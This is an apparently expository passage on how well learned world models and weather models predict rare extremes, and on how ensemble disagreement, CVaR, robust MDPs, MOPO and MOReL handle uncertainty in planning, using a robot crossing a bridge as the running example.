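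The choice of storms affects these results. Chalumeau and colleagues included only storms that reached hurricane strength, and started each forecast 12 hours before the first recorded wind speed. As in the forecaster's dilemma, even a perfect ensemble would look too weak, because it would correctly include some members in which the storm never becomes a hurricane. This probably does not explain the whole bias, which already appears at short lead times, when the storm's development is less uncertain. The selection also prevents the test from measuring how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

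The location scores also leave out ensemble members in which no matching storm appeared, and 12 of the 53 storms in 2025 dropped out because too few members produced a match. Chalumeau and colleagues point to TCBench, another cyclone test, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the learned ensembles it was compared with.

### Seen elsewhere and seen nowhere

The cyclones of 2025 were rare, but GenCast's training data go back to 1979 and contain many strong cyclones. The 2025 storms therefore resemble the icy bridge more than the flooded one.

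Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the harder case in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an extreme event that is plausible but has not yet been observed. To create artificial gray swans, they trained two versions of FourCastNet, an older relative of FourCastNet 3 that gives a single forecast instead of an ensemble. One version trained on all the data, and the other trained on data without cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the top three on the five-point scale. They then tested both on real category 5 cyclones.

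The version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them accurately, and it did not generalize from the many weaker ones in its training data. Yet its accuracy on global weather was about the same as that of the version trained on all the data. This is experimental evidence that an average score can stay the same while a model loses its ability to predict the most dangerous cases, as in the bridge example with its invented numbers. The experiment measured accuracy, not calibration, but averaging can hide failures in rare cases for both.

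Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that excluded strong cyclones from just one ocean region, such as the North Atlantic. These versions had some skill on category 5 storms in that region, so they had learned something from strong storms elsewhere. That learning might not have carried over, because coastlines and other local features distinguish one region from another.

The difference matters when deciding what data to collect. A robot that has never encountered ice on a particular bridge may still cope if its training data include ice on other bridges. If the data contain no ice, thousands of crossings of wet bridges may not help, even though wet ground is also slippery.

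In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested weather models on record heat, cold and wind. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it was more extreme than any at the same place in the same month from 1979 to 2017. ECMWF's physics-based model had smaller errors than the learned models on all three kinds of record. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken.

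Weather that breaks records in one place can be normal in another. Temperatures above 40 °C in eastern England broke the national record in July 2022, but they are normal in Baghdad in July. A learned model's training data therefore includes such values, though not in those surroundings, and the results on cyclones suggest that the model should be able to use some of what it learned from other places.

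The learned models may have done badly partly because they gave a single forecast, which training tends to push towards the average of the possible outcomes. Ensembles do not have to average in this way. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* reports that learned models that give probabilities beat physics-based ones on record heat, the opposite ranking. A record hotter than every member of an ensemble does not by itself prove miscalibration. The temperature should exceed all 50 members of a calibrated ensemble on about 2% of all days, but on a much larger share of days selected because they broke a record.

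*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* finds that the ranking of four single-forecast models also depends on the choice of score. It uses the same definition of a record as Zhang and colleagues and tests every model on the same 708 starting times in 2022, so differences in the test cases cannot explain why the ranking changes.

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Learned models can predict rare events very well when those events resemble something in their training data, and they seem to predict a storm's path more easily than its strength. The path depends largely on the winds that carry the storm, which a model can learn from ordinary days, whereas extreme strength appears only in extreme storms. The success of GenCast and FGN in 2025 does not contradict Sun and colleagues' result, because nobody had removed strong cyclones from those two models'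 training data. Their success also doesn't show whether an ensemble model would cope better with such a gap.

### What a forecast can show about control

Weather is a useful test partly because a model's forecasts don't affect the weather, and no planner picks the forecasts that look best. If a learned model still underestimates extreme winds, engineers have good reason to expect similar errors in a world model that a planner searches. But a good forecast is much weaker evidence that a planner would be safe.

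How much an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a harbour lowers its cranes whenever the chance of winds above 30 metres per second is at least 10%. The true chance is 20%, and winds above 35 are impossible. A model predicts the storm's exact location but makes every wind 15% too weak. It therefore never predicts winds above 29.75 metres per second, and the harbour leaves its cranes up. The same forecast would be excellent for a ship's captain who only needs to know where the storm is to avoid it.

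If the bias is the same in every storm, the harbour can correct for it by checking for winds above 25.5 instead. But a correction based on common storms would be too small for the worst ones if the bias grew with the strength of the storm, as the errors on weather records did.

Testing a model on weather forecasts also can't show whether it responds correctly to actions, because the forecaster doesn't take any. Such a test would miss a model that predicts the same future whatever a robot does. To find that failure, engineers have to compare the results of different actions from similar states.

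Searching a model also finds futures that ordinary sampling misses. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the weather of September 2022 that would turn Hurricane Fiona towards the east coast of the United States. None of 1,000 randomly altered forecasts came close to the storm they found. They do not claim to know how likely that storm is. A planner searches over actions instead of starting conditions, but it can reach equally unusual situations in a model, where past forecasts provide little evidence of the model's accuracy.

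Hansen and Wang found that prediction and control did not always improve together. Before any new training, the model's predicted videos of unseen tasks were far worse than a frozen frame, but a planner using the model still scored more than twice as well as random actions. Training on random actions made the videos much better, while the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. With so few attempts, the fall may be due to chance, but the large gain in prediction brought no visible gain in control. Hansen and Wang suggest this is because a planner with a goal visits only a narrow part of all possible states, which random actions may seldom reach. Training on an expert's recordings gave slightly better videos than training on random actions, and a much higher planning score, because the recordings came from the states that matter for the task.

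## Does disagreement between models reveal the errors?

Disagreement between models reveals many of their errors, but not the ones they all share. In some world models, disagreement also shrinks during a long imagined rollout while the real error keeps growing. Even where disagreement tracks the error, it measures uncertainty about the next state, not how harmful that state would be.

Hansen and Wang took their warning signals from a single model. The more common approach is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ.

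### Separating chance from ignorance

Many current methods build on PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), which Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. It can estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately:

1. Make five data sets from a log of $N$ transitions. For each one, draw $N$ transitions at random, returning each to the log before the next draw. Each data set then contains some transitions several times and misses about 37% of them.
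2. Train one neural network on each data set. Given a state and an action, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the next state.
3. Start 20 imagined copies of the robot in its current state and assign each copy to one network. Move each copy forward by sampling from its network's predictions.
4. Measure the variance among copies that share a network, and average it over the five networks. This is the aleatoric part.
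5. Average the copies within each network, and take the variance of the five averages. This is the epistemic part.

For a single step and a single quantity, such as the robot's sideways position, the total variance is

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{b=1}^{5}\sigma_b^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{b=1}^{5}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the five means. The left-hand sum is aleatoric and the right-hand sum is epistemic.

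A network learns $\sigma^2$ from its training loss, which for each recorded next state $s'$ is

$$\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log\sigma^2.$$

A larger variance shrinks the left-hand term but increases the right-hand one. The loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error in similar situations, so the network learns how noisy each situation is.

The random draws make the networks differ most where data are scarce. If the log contains only one record of an event, there is an 89% chance that some of the five networks train on it and others don't. An event with 10,000 records makes up nearly the same share of each of the five data sets.

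PETS learned to control a simulated running robot with an eighth of the experience that a leading method without a world model needed. But its planner scores each plan by the average reward over the imagined copies, so it doesn't specifically avoid plans on which the networks disagree. Later methods use disagreement directly, for instance by subtracting it from the reward. Chua and colleagues warn that a network's $\sigma^2$ can take arbitrary values for inputs unlike its training data, so the aleatoric estimate is least reliable in rare states.

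### Five networks on the bridge

Suppose an ensemble predicts how far the delivery robot will drift sideways on the bridge. The log contains thousands of ordinary crossings and three on ice in a gale. It contains many crossings in rain but none in a flood, and a sheet of moving water looks much like a wet deck to the robot's camera.

| Situation | Mean drift predicted by each network (cm) | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation | True mean drift |
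|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 1 | 0.06 | 2 |
| Ice and gale | 5, 10, 20, 30, 35 | 5 | 11.4 | 25 |
| Flood | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 1 | 0.06 | 200 |

On an ordinary crossing, the networks agree and are right. For the gale, each network trained on a different mixture of the three records, so they disagree, which correctly indicates that their predictions are poor. In the flood, they agree as closely as on an ordinary crossing, but they are wrong, because the water would carry the robot 2 metres sideways and off the bridge.

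An identity shows what disagreement can and can't measure. If $y$ is the true value, then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_b(\mu_b-y)^2 = (\bar\mu-y)^2 + \frac{1}{5}\sum_b(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The networks' average squared error equals their shared error plus their disagreement. In the gale, the shared error contributes 25 and disagreement contributes 130. In the flood, the shared error contributes about 38,800 and disagreement contributes 0.004. Disagreement is a good guide to the total error only if the shared error is small or rises and falls with disagreement.

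Resampling the log can't produce a record that the log doesn't contain, so training 50 networks instead of five might not help. In the example of two worlds with the same log, a Bayesian would assign some probability to the world where the middle of the bridge has washed away. An ensemble represents only the worlds that its networks happened to learn, and nothing in the data would lead any of them to learn the one with the damaged bridge.

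### Ranking errors and sizing them

Engineers can turn an ensemble's predictions into a warning signal in several ways, and the choice matters. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) compared six such measures on two simulated robots, the runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. They began with recordings of policies that had not produced the training data.

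They then made a harder test from policies trained inside the world model with no penalty for uncertainty. They picked the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed each imagined state and action in the simulator to find the true next state. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the squared prediction error. It omits total variance, which did about as well as the standard deviation.

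| Measure | HalfCheetah, recorded | HalfCheetah, imagined | Hopper, recorded | Hopper, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest gap between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise any network predicts | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

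The total standard deviation, which combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, ranked the errors best. The two worst measures hardly worked on HalfCheetah, although published methods had used both. Even the best measure became less reliable on HalfCheetah when the policy was exploiting the model, which is when detecting errors matters most for planning.

These simulators were deterministic, so none of the total uncertainty came from real randomness. But on the dry bridge, a measure that includes aleatoric uncertainty would partly reflect risks the model has already learned correctly.

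Rare, large errors are harder to detect than these correlations suggest. When one case was drawn from the largest 1% of errors and another from the rest, the total standard deviation was higher for the large error 93% of the time. But its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct across different alarm thresholds, was only 0.25. An engineer who used the standard deviation to catch the worst errors would have to accept many false alarms.

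Lu and colleagues also found that the measures detected large errors better than they detected states far from the training data. An ensemble can be confident in such states because its networks have generalised correctly, or because of feature collapse, a known problem in which the networks convert very different inputs into nearly the same internal representation, as happens with the flood and the rain.

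*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested whether disagreement between models also matches the size of their errors. It used the released version of RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot, and ten 20-second recordings of the robot walking. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% expected if disagreement had matched the size of the errors and the errors were normally distributed.

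Part of the cause was that, in long predictions, the released code gives all five networks the same average prediction to continue from after every step, so their differences never build up. When each network continued from its own prediction instead, coverage rose to 33%. The five networks also share most of their layers, so they can disagree only about the information those layers pass on.

The estimate of chance failed for a different reason. The released code takes a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the true state. The expected penalty is

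$$(\mu-s')^2+\sigma^2,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma$ is zero, however noisy the robot's movements are. Training therefore pushed the networks to predict no noise at all.

Singh partly corrected the disagreement by rescaling it separately for each prediction length. This restored coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, so the corrected values were still inaccurate for the largest errors. A good ranking may be enough for a planner that only compares plans, but a rule such as "keep three standard deviations from the edge" needs the right scale. Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the study does not show how much the wrong scale would affect behaviour.

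### Agreement on a wrong future

An ensemble can also fail because the imagined robot leaves the situation that caused the disagreement. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues studied this in *Biased Dreams* (2026), using the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the latent world model used by earlier Dreamer agents. Their four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah run, a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged robot run. They trained an agent five times on each task and measured disagreement among five extra networks that predicted the next latent state.

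For each trained agent, Berger and colleagues selected the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. The agent's policy then acted inside the model for 50 steps. A decoder converted the latent states into body positions, and the researchers ran the same actions in the simulator to see where the body would have gone.

Disagreement between the models began high from unfamiliar starts but soon fell to the level of the familiar starts, while the gap between imagined and real positions kept growing in both cases. Predicted rewards were also consistently too high. They were accurate when the model received a new observation before each prediction, so the overestimates came from predicting from its own imagined states.

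Disagreement at a given step measures uncertainty about what follows the current imagined state, not whether the real robot would be in that state. Suppose a robot stumbles and falls, but the model wrongly predicts that it recovers. The next prediction then starts from a normal stride. The networks' predictions agree because that stride appears thousands of times in their training data, even though the real robot is on the ground.

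Berger and colleagues propose that the RSSM's imagined rollouts are pulled towards latent states that are common in its training data. A trained agent spends much of its time in states with high rewards, so this pull could also raise the predicted reward. They plotted the rollouts in two dimensions and saw unfamiliar ones join the usual paths. But when an ensemble predicted physical states directly in a similar running task, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high.

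They describe this evidence as qualitative. The plots show selected rollouts from the best training run on each task, and their two dimensions leave out most of each latent state. They have no formal explanation for the pull, but they suspect that it comes from how such models learn their latent states and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove it.

One part of the result is weaker because the unfamiliar starting states were chosen for having the highest disagreement. Disagreement would probably fall somewhat from there even without any pull, just as the hottest day of a year is usually followed by a cooler one. The familiar starts provide better evidence, because the error grew while disagreement stayed low. The decoder probably did not cause that growth, since positions stayed accurate when the same decoder was given new observations.

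One response is to end a rollout as soon as disagreement becomes high, as *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) proposed. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies a similar rule to a world model with five prediction networks on a shared base. Such a rule could help with the unfamiliar starts, where the warning came at the beginning, but it would do little for the familiar starts, where disagreement did not rise.

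### Uncertain is not the same as dangerous

Even if disagreement measured an ensemble's errors perfectly, it could be a poor guide to safety. Suppose the log contained 10,000 icy crossings, half of which ended in a fall. The five networks would learn this risk accurately, so they would all predict about 0.5 and their disagreement would be close to zero. On a newly laid gravel path, they might disagree widely about the robot's speed, even though nothing there could harm it. A planner that avoided disagreement and ignored the predicted falls would choose the ice over the gravel.

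Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, reports an experiment in which a simulated robot collided more often when its planner penalised uncertainty. The single-author paper was written for a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The robot moves through a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It senses distances with a 32-beam lidar and cannot observe the obstacles' movements directly. At each step, the planner compares 50 sequences of ten actions by predicted distance to the goal plus a weighted penalty.

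Wang tried four penalties, based on the ensemble's disagreement, a small network's estimate of the chance of collision, the distance to the nearest obstacle along the planned path, and the time until the robot would come too close to an obstacle. The network learned from about 50,000 past steps labelled by whether a collision followed. Each setting used the same 200 starting arrangements.

| Penalty | Collisions at weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
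|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision risk | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between model uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang explains that a moving obstacle becomes predictable once the robot has observed it, so uncertainty near it is low. Penalising uncertainty can then push the robot out of open but unpredictable areas and towards obstacles.

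All four types of world model in the paper passed a test of average calibration. Calibration therefore didn't prevent the failure, although the test could have missed small errors.

The evidence that the uncertainty penalty caused harm is weaker than the evidence that the alternatives helped. Wang reports no significance test for the rise from 26% to 34%. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. But the two sets shared starting arrangements, so a paired test could give a stronger or weaker result. The difference between 34% with the penalty and 14% with the learned collision risk is highly significant in Wang's paired test.

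It is also unclear which world model this experiment used. In a separate comparison without penalties, the four types had collision rates of 12%, 14%, 18% and 38%, none of which matches the starting rate of 26%. The comparison of penalties omits how often the robot reached its goal, which matters because a robot can avoid many collisions by hardly moving.

The planner's cost contained no term for collisions apart from the penalty under test, so disagreement had to serve as the estimate of danger. A planner would normally subtract disagreement from a reward that already counts predicted collisions. The experiment is good evidence that disagreement alone can't estimate danger, but it doesn't show that adding disagreement to a working estimate would make a robot less safe. *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* constrains predicted safety costs and model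 uncertainty separately.

The better penalties also relied on information that a robot may not have elsewhere. Distance to an obstacle almost defines a collision, so it separated collisions from safe steps perfectly. The learned estimate needed past collisions to train on. On the bridge, the robot could measure its distance from the edge, but no distance sensor would detect that the middle span was weak. Learning the risk from outcomes would require the robot to fall. Wang limits the claim to settings with hidden variables and sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe states. Wang also says that uncertainty penalties work better when the robot can observe everything and the dynamics are smooth.

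### Why a signal works in one study and fails in another

Hansen and Wang's signals worked well on held-out recordings, which are the easiest test because they contain real states and actions that resemble the training data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested disagreement both close to the training data and further away. Five separately trained predictors with the same image encoder predicted a running robot's state five steps ahead. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the starting states and actions came from a policy trained for the task, and 0.027 when they came from random behaviour. In a follow-up test, which varied the starting states and the actions separately, disagreement became a worse guide to error as either moved away from what the policy would normally produce.

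These predictions ran only five steps ahead, compared with 50 in *Biased Dreams*, so disagreement can become uninformative even over a short horizon. Vakalis also tested whether the predictions were pulled towards familiar states. They moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the combined pattern Vakalis had specified in advance was not clear enough to confirm the effect.

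An obvious fix is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. In the same five predictors, this raised the rank correlation with error by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula unchanged to two other kinds of world model, where disagreement alone had correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. Adding the distance measure lowered them by 0.020 and 0.028. The drops are small, but they show that a correction tuned on one model may not suit another.

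Prediction length doesn't fully explain the different results either. Singh found a high rank correlation between disagreement and error at 100 steps, while Berger and colleagues found in *Biased Dreams* that disagreement stopped tracking error within 50. Singh's model predicted physical quantities, such as joint positions, using recorded actions. In *Biased Dreams*, a policy chose each action from an imagined latent state, so a wrong state could also change later actions. Neither study shows whether the type of state or the source of the actions matters more.

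A planner makes the test even harder because it chooses among plans after seeing the disagreement signal. Suppose 100 plans lead to a fall, and the models disagree strongly about 90 of them. The signal detects 90% of the bad plans, but a planner that rejects plans with high disagreement may still choose one of the other ten if the model predicts a high reward for it. The share of bad plans detected is therefore weak evidence of whether the chosen plan is safe.

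Engineers therefore need to test a signal on plans that the planner selects, over the number of steps it looks ahead, and against the harm they want to prevent. Wang suggests rejecting a signal before use if its correlation with the harmful outcome is below 0.3, which would have excluded disagreement in the arena. That check needs labelled outcomes, including some harmful ones, and the log contains none for the flooded bridge.

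## Does planning for the worst plausible model solve the problem?

Planning for the worst plausible model protects an agent only from dangers that appear in at least one of the models it considers plausible. Even then, the agent may avoid safe actions indefinitely because it never collects the evidence that would show they are safe.

People use the word "caution" for two attitudes that need different methods, and a planner can have either without the other. On the dry bridge, the robot knows that the risk of a fall is 1 in 10,000, but it may still prefer a certain loss of 10 points to a tiny chance of losing 1,000. This is aversion to bad luck, which concerns aleatoric uncertainty. On the flooded bridge, the robot doesn't know the risk, and it may plan as if the middle span were gone. This is caution about which model is true, which concerns epistemic uncertainty.

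### Aversion to bad luck

A common way to build in aversion to bad luck is to minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases. If $q(u)$ is the loss at quantile $u$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du.$$

On the dry bridge, falls make up 1 in 100 of the worst 1% of crossings. The average loss is 0.1 over all crossings but 10 over that worst 1%, the same as the loss from taking the detour. With $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the average loss over the worst crossings is 100, so a planner that minimises it takes the detour.

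CVaR is awkward for planners because it doesn't add up over steps as expected losses do. Suppose each of two steps has an independent 1% chance of a loss of 100. The 1% CVaR of each step is 100, but the 1% CVaR of the total is only 101, because the two losses seldom happen together. Yassin and Wen (2026), in *RiskZero*, deal with this by estimating the distribution of the total return. Their method extends MuZero's tree search:

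1. Follow a branch of the tree and draw samples of the return so far, the rewards along the branch and the return expected afterwards.
2. Add these up to get samples of the total return.
3. Sort the totals and average them, giving more weight to the worst ones.
4. Pass this average back up the tree, so that the search favours actions whose bad outcomes are less bad.

Yassin and Wen prove that the method converges to the best risk-sensitive policy among those that don't change over time. They report that it consistently did better than earlier risk-sensitive methods on tasks with image inputs and on larger combinatorial problems. So far it handles only deterministic transitions and discrete actions. Its model predicts one next state for each action and represents chance through distributions of rewards and returns.

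None of this helps with a disaster that the model considers impossible. A standard identity shows why:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}], \qquad \text{where } Q(x) \le \frac{P(x)}{\alpha} \text{ for every outcome } x.$$

$P$ is the model's distribution, and $Q$ is any distribution that meets the condition. Minimising CVaR therefore means planning for the worst allowed reweighting of the model's predictions. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the reweighting can raise a probability of 0.0001 to 0.01, but a probability of zero stays at zero. If the model assigns zero probability to a fall from the flooded bridge, the CVaR of crossing is zero for every $\alpha$, so the planner crosses.

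A probability that is far too low causes a similar problem. The dry-day model from earlier gives a fall on ice a probability of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the planner would treat the risk as 10% and take the detour on ice. The model gives the same risk on dry days, so the planner would take the detour then too. It would lose 10 points per trip, compared with 0.11 for a planner that knows the true risks.

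A planner that is averse to bad luck also needs a better model. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a model good enough for maximizing average return may not be good enough for risk-sensitive planning. For example, a model that replaces the small risk on the dry bridge with a certain loss of 0.1 has the right expected loss, but its 1% CVaR is 0.1 instead of 10. Kastner and colleagues propose a stricter standard that works for any measure of risk, but it is intractable, so they also give a practical version for measures chosen in advance.

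Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that training on CVaR is also inefficient. With $\alpha = 1\%$, a standard method that simulates 10,000 crossings learns from only the worst 100. Luo and Delage add a quantile-based term that lets training use all the samples.

### The worst transition probabilities in a set

Robust Markov decision processes address uncertainty about the model itself. In Iyengar (2002), *Robust dynamic programming*, each state and action has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions instead of a single one. The planner assumes that the worst member of the set applies:

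$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), Nilim and El Ghaoui plan for the worst plausible model because the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in the transition probabilities, and estimates of those probabilities are often far from accurate. Their conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), describes sets of plausible transition probabilities for which planning for the worst case takes practically no more computation than ordinary planning.

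Engineers can build the sets from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* derives a confidence region from the observed history and then finds the policy with the best worst-case performance in that region. On the bridge, with separate 95% intervals for each condition, this gives:

| Condition | Falls in the log | Plausible risk | Worst-case cost of crossing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10 in 99,900 | 0.005% to 0.018% | 0.18 | cross |
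| Ice | 50 in 100 | 40% to 60% | 600 | detour |
| Flood | no crossings | 0% to 100% | 1,000 | detour |
| Dry and ice pooled | 60 in 100,000 | 0.046% to 0.077% | 0.77 | cross |

Robust planning works well in the top three rows. The planner crosses where it has plenty of good evidence and takes the detour where it has none. But if the robot can't recognise ice, the bottom row applies to every crossing, and the planner drives onto the ice even when it plans for the worst case it considers. The interval in that row is correct for the average risk, so pessimism about the average doesn't help.

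The shape of the set matters too. Engineers often include every distribution $p$ within some distance of the estimate $\hat{p}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If they limit $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}$, any outcome with an estimated probability of zero has a probability of zero throughout the set, as with CVaR. If they swap $p$ and $\hat{p}$, the set can include new disasters. For example, suppose $\hat{p}$ comes from $n$ safe crossings and gives a fall no probability. A distribution with fall probability $q$ then has a divergence of $-\log(1-q)$. A limit of $(\log 20)/n$ gives

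$$q \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is the bound for a run of safe crossings that came up earlier with the flooded bridge.

Iyengar's results need the sets to be rectangular, meaning that the worst distribution for one state and action can be chosen independently of all the others. The planner can then solve the problem one state at a time, but the combined worst case may be impossible. Suppose one of the two bridges on a route is under repair, which adds 6 points of delay, but the engineers don't know which one. The route has a delay of 6 either way. A rectangular set allows both bridges to be under repair at once, so the robust planner counts 12 and chooses a detour with a delay of 10.

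### A penalty where the model is unsure

Listing the plausible distributions for every state is impractical when the states are camera images or a robot's joint angles. Two methods from 2020 use simpler forms of pessimism for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to learn a policy from a fixed log without trying out actions.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

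$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, then $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in the theory. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, a possible error of 0.01 at one step results in a penalty of about one point.

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Let $V(\pi)$ be the true value of a policy, $\hat V(\pi)$ its value in the model and $U(\pi)$ the discounted sum of $u$ that the policy collects in the model. Yu and colleagues show that the true and imagined values differ by at most $\lambda U(\pi)$. The penalised value $\tilde V(\pi) = \hat V(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi)$ can therefore never exceed the true value. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest penalised value, then for any other policy $\pi$

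$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde V(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde V(\pi) = \hat V(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi) \ge V(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi).$$

The chosen policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. It should do about as well as the policy that produced the log, since the model is usually accurate in the situations that policy encounters.

This argument depends on $u$ being a true upper bound in every state and action, including those missing from the log. Yu and colleagues assume such a bound in the theorem but don't have one in practice. Their program instead uses the largest noise that any network in an ensemble predicts, which they acknowledge "lacks theoretical guarantees", and they tune $\lambda$ by hand. In the earlier example, five networks mistake a flood for rain and all predict little noise, so the penalty is small where the model is most wrong.

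The penalty raised average scores. Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with an otherwise similar method without the penalty, using 12 logs of simulated walking robots from D4RL, a standard set of offline tests. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12. The exception was a log of the one-legged Hopper that contained expert behaviour. On a scale where an expert gets 100, MOPO scored 24 on that log, the version without a penalty scored 56, and simply imitating the log scored 112.

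Robots trained with pessimism could still go beyond the behavior in the log. In one test, the log showed a simulated cheetah running, and the new task was to jump while running. MOPO earned about 4,000 points, compared with 1,800 for the best recorded attempt and 3,000 for the version without a penalty. MOPO could do this because the model was still fairly accurate for jumps.

### A dead end for unknown states

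*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the model's next-state distribution is guaranteed to be within a distance $\alpha$ of the true one. Any unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step.

If $\kappa$ equals the largest possible loss per step, $R_{\max}$, no real future can be worse than HALT. Entering an unknown state therefore can't look better in the pessimistic model than it really is. Assuming that the starting states are known, the value $V_p$ in the pessimistic model satisfies

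$$V(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big] \;\le\; V_p(\pi) \;\le\; V(\pi) + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $T$ is the time at which the policy would first take an unknown action in the real world.

The right-hand inequality limits how much the pessimistic model can overestimate a policy's value, and the left-hand one limits how much it can underestimate it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\gamma^T$ is 0.37 if the policy first reaches an unknown state after 100 steps and 0.007 if it does so after 500, so unknown states matter much less when the policy reaches them late.

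The bound is useful only if the model is very accurate in the known region. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the model could still overestimate a policy's value by 198 points, when all possible values lie between −100 and 100. Reducing this to 2 points would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.0001.

In practice, Kidambi and colleagues count a state and action as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. This rule has the same weakness as MOPO's penalty, because a flood counts as known if all the networks agree about it, even if they are wrong. Still, the rule helped prevent exploitation of the model on four simulated robots. Without the HALT state, learning went well at first, but on three of the robots performance could fall quickly after a few hundred training steps. With the HALT state, learning was much steadier, and the value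 in the pessimistic model never exceeded the real value by much.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove a limit on every offline method. They construct environments in which the best policy spends some time in states and actions missing from the log, and show that any method that learns only from the log must fall short of that policy. Their bound on MOReL's shortfall matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor. In the worst case, pessimism therefore uses the log nearly as well as any method can, but it can't make up for transitions missing from the log.

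MOReL ends a simulated rollout with a large penalty when the policy leaves the region the model knows, while MOPO lets the rollout continue and subtracts a penalty that grows with the model's estimated error. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's approach because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. This suits a robot that can recover from a stumble better than it suits a bridge, where the first risky step may cause irreversible failure.

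### What later methods changed

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a widely used training algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in each update, and applies the result to real robots. The most important change for robots is that the penalty depends on epistemic uncertainty instead of the noise that the networks predict. Singh's results on RWM-U, a model from the same line of research, suggest that such a penalty is hard to tune. Disagreement needed a different correction depending on how far ahead the model was predicting, so no single value of $\lambda$ would be right.

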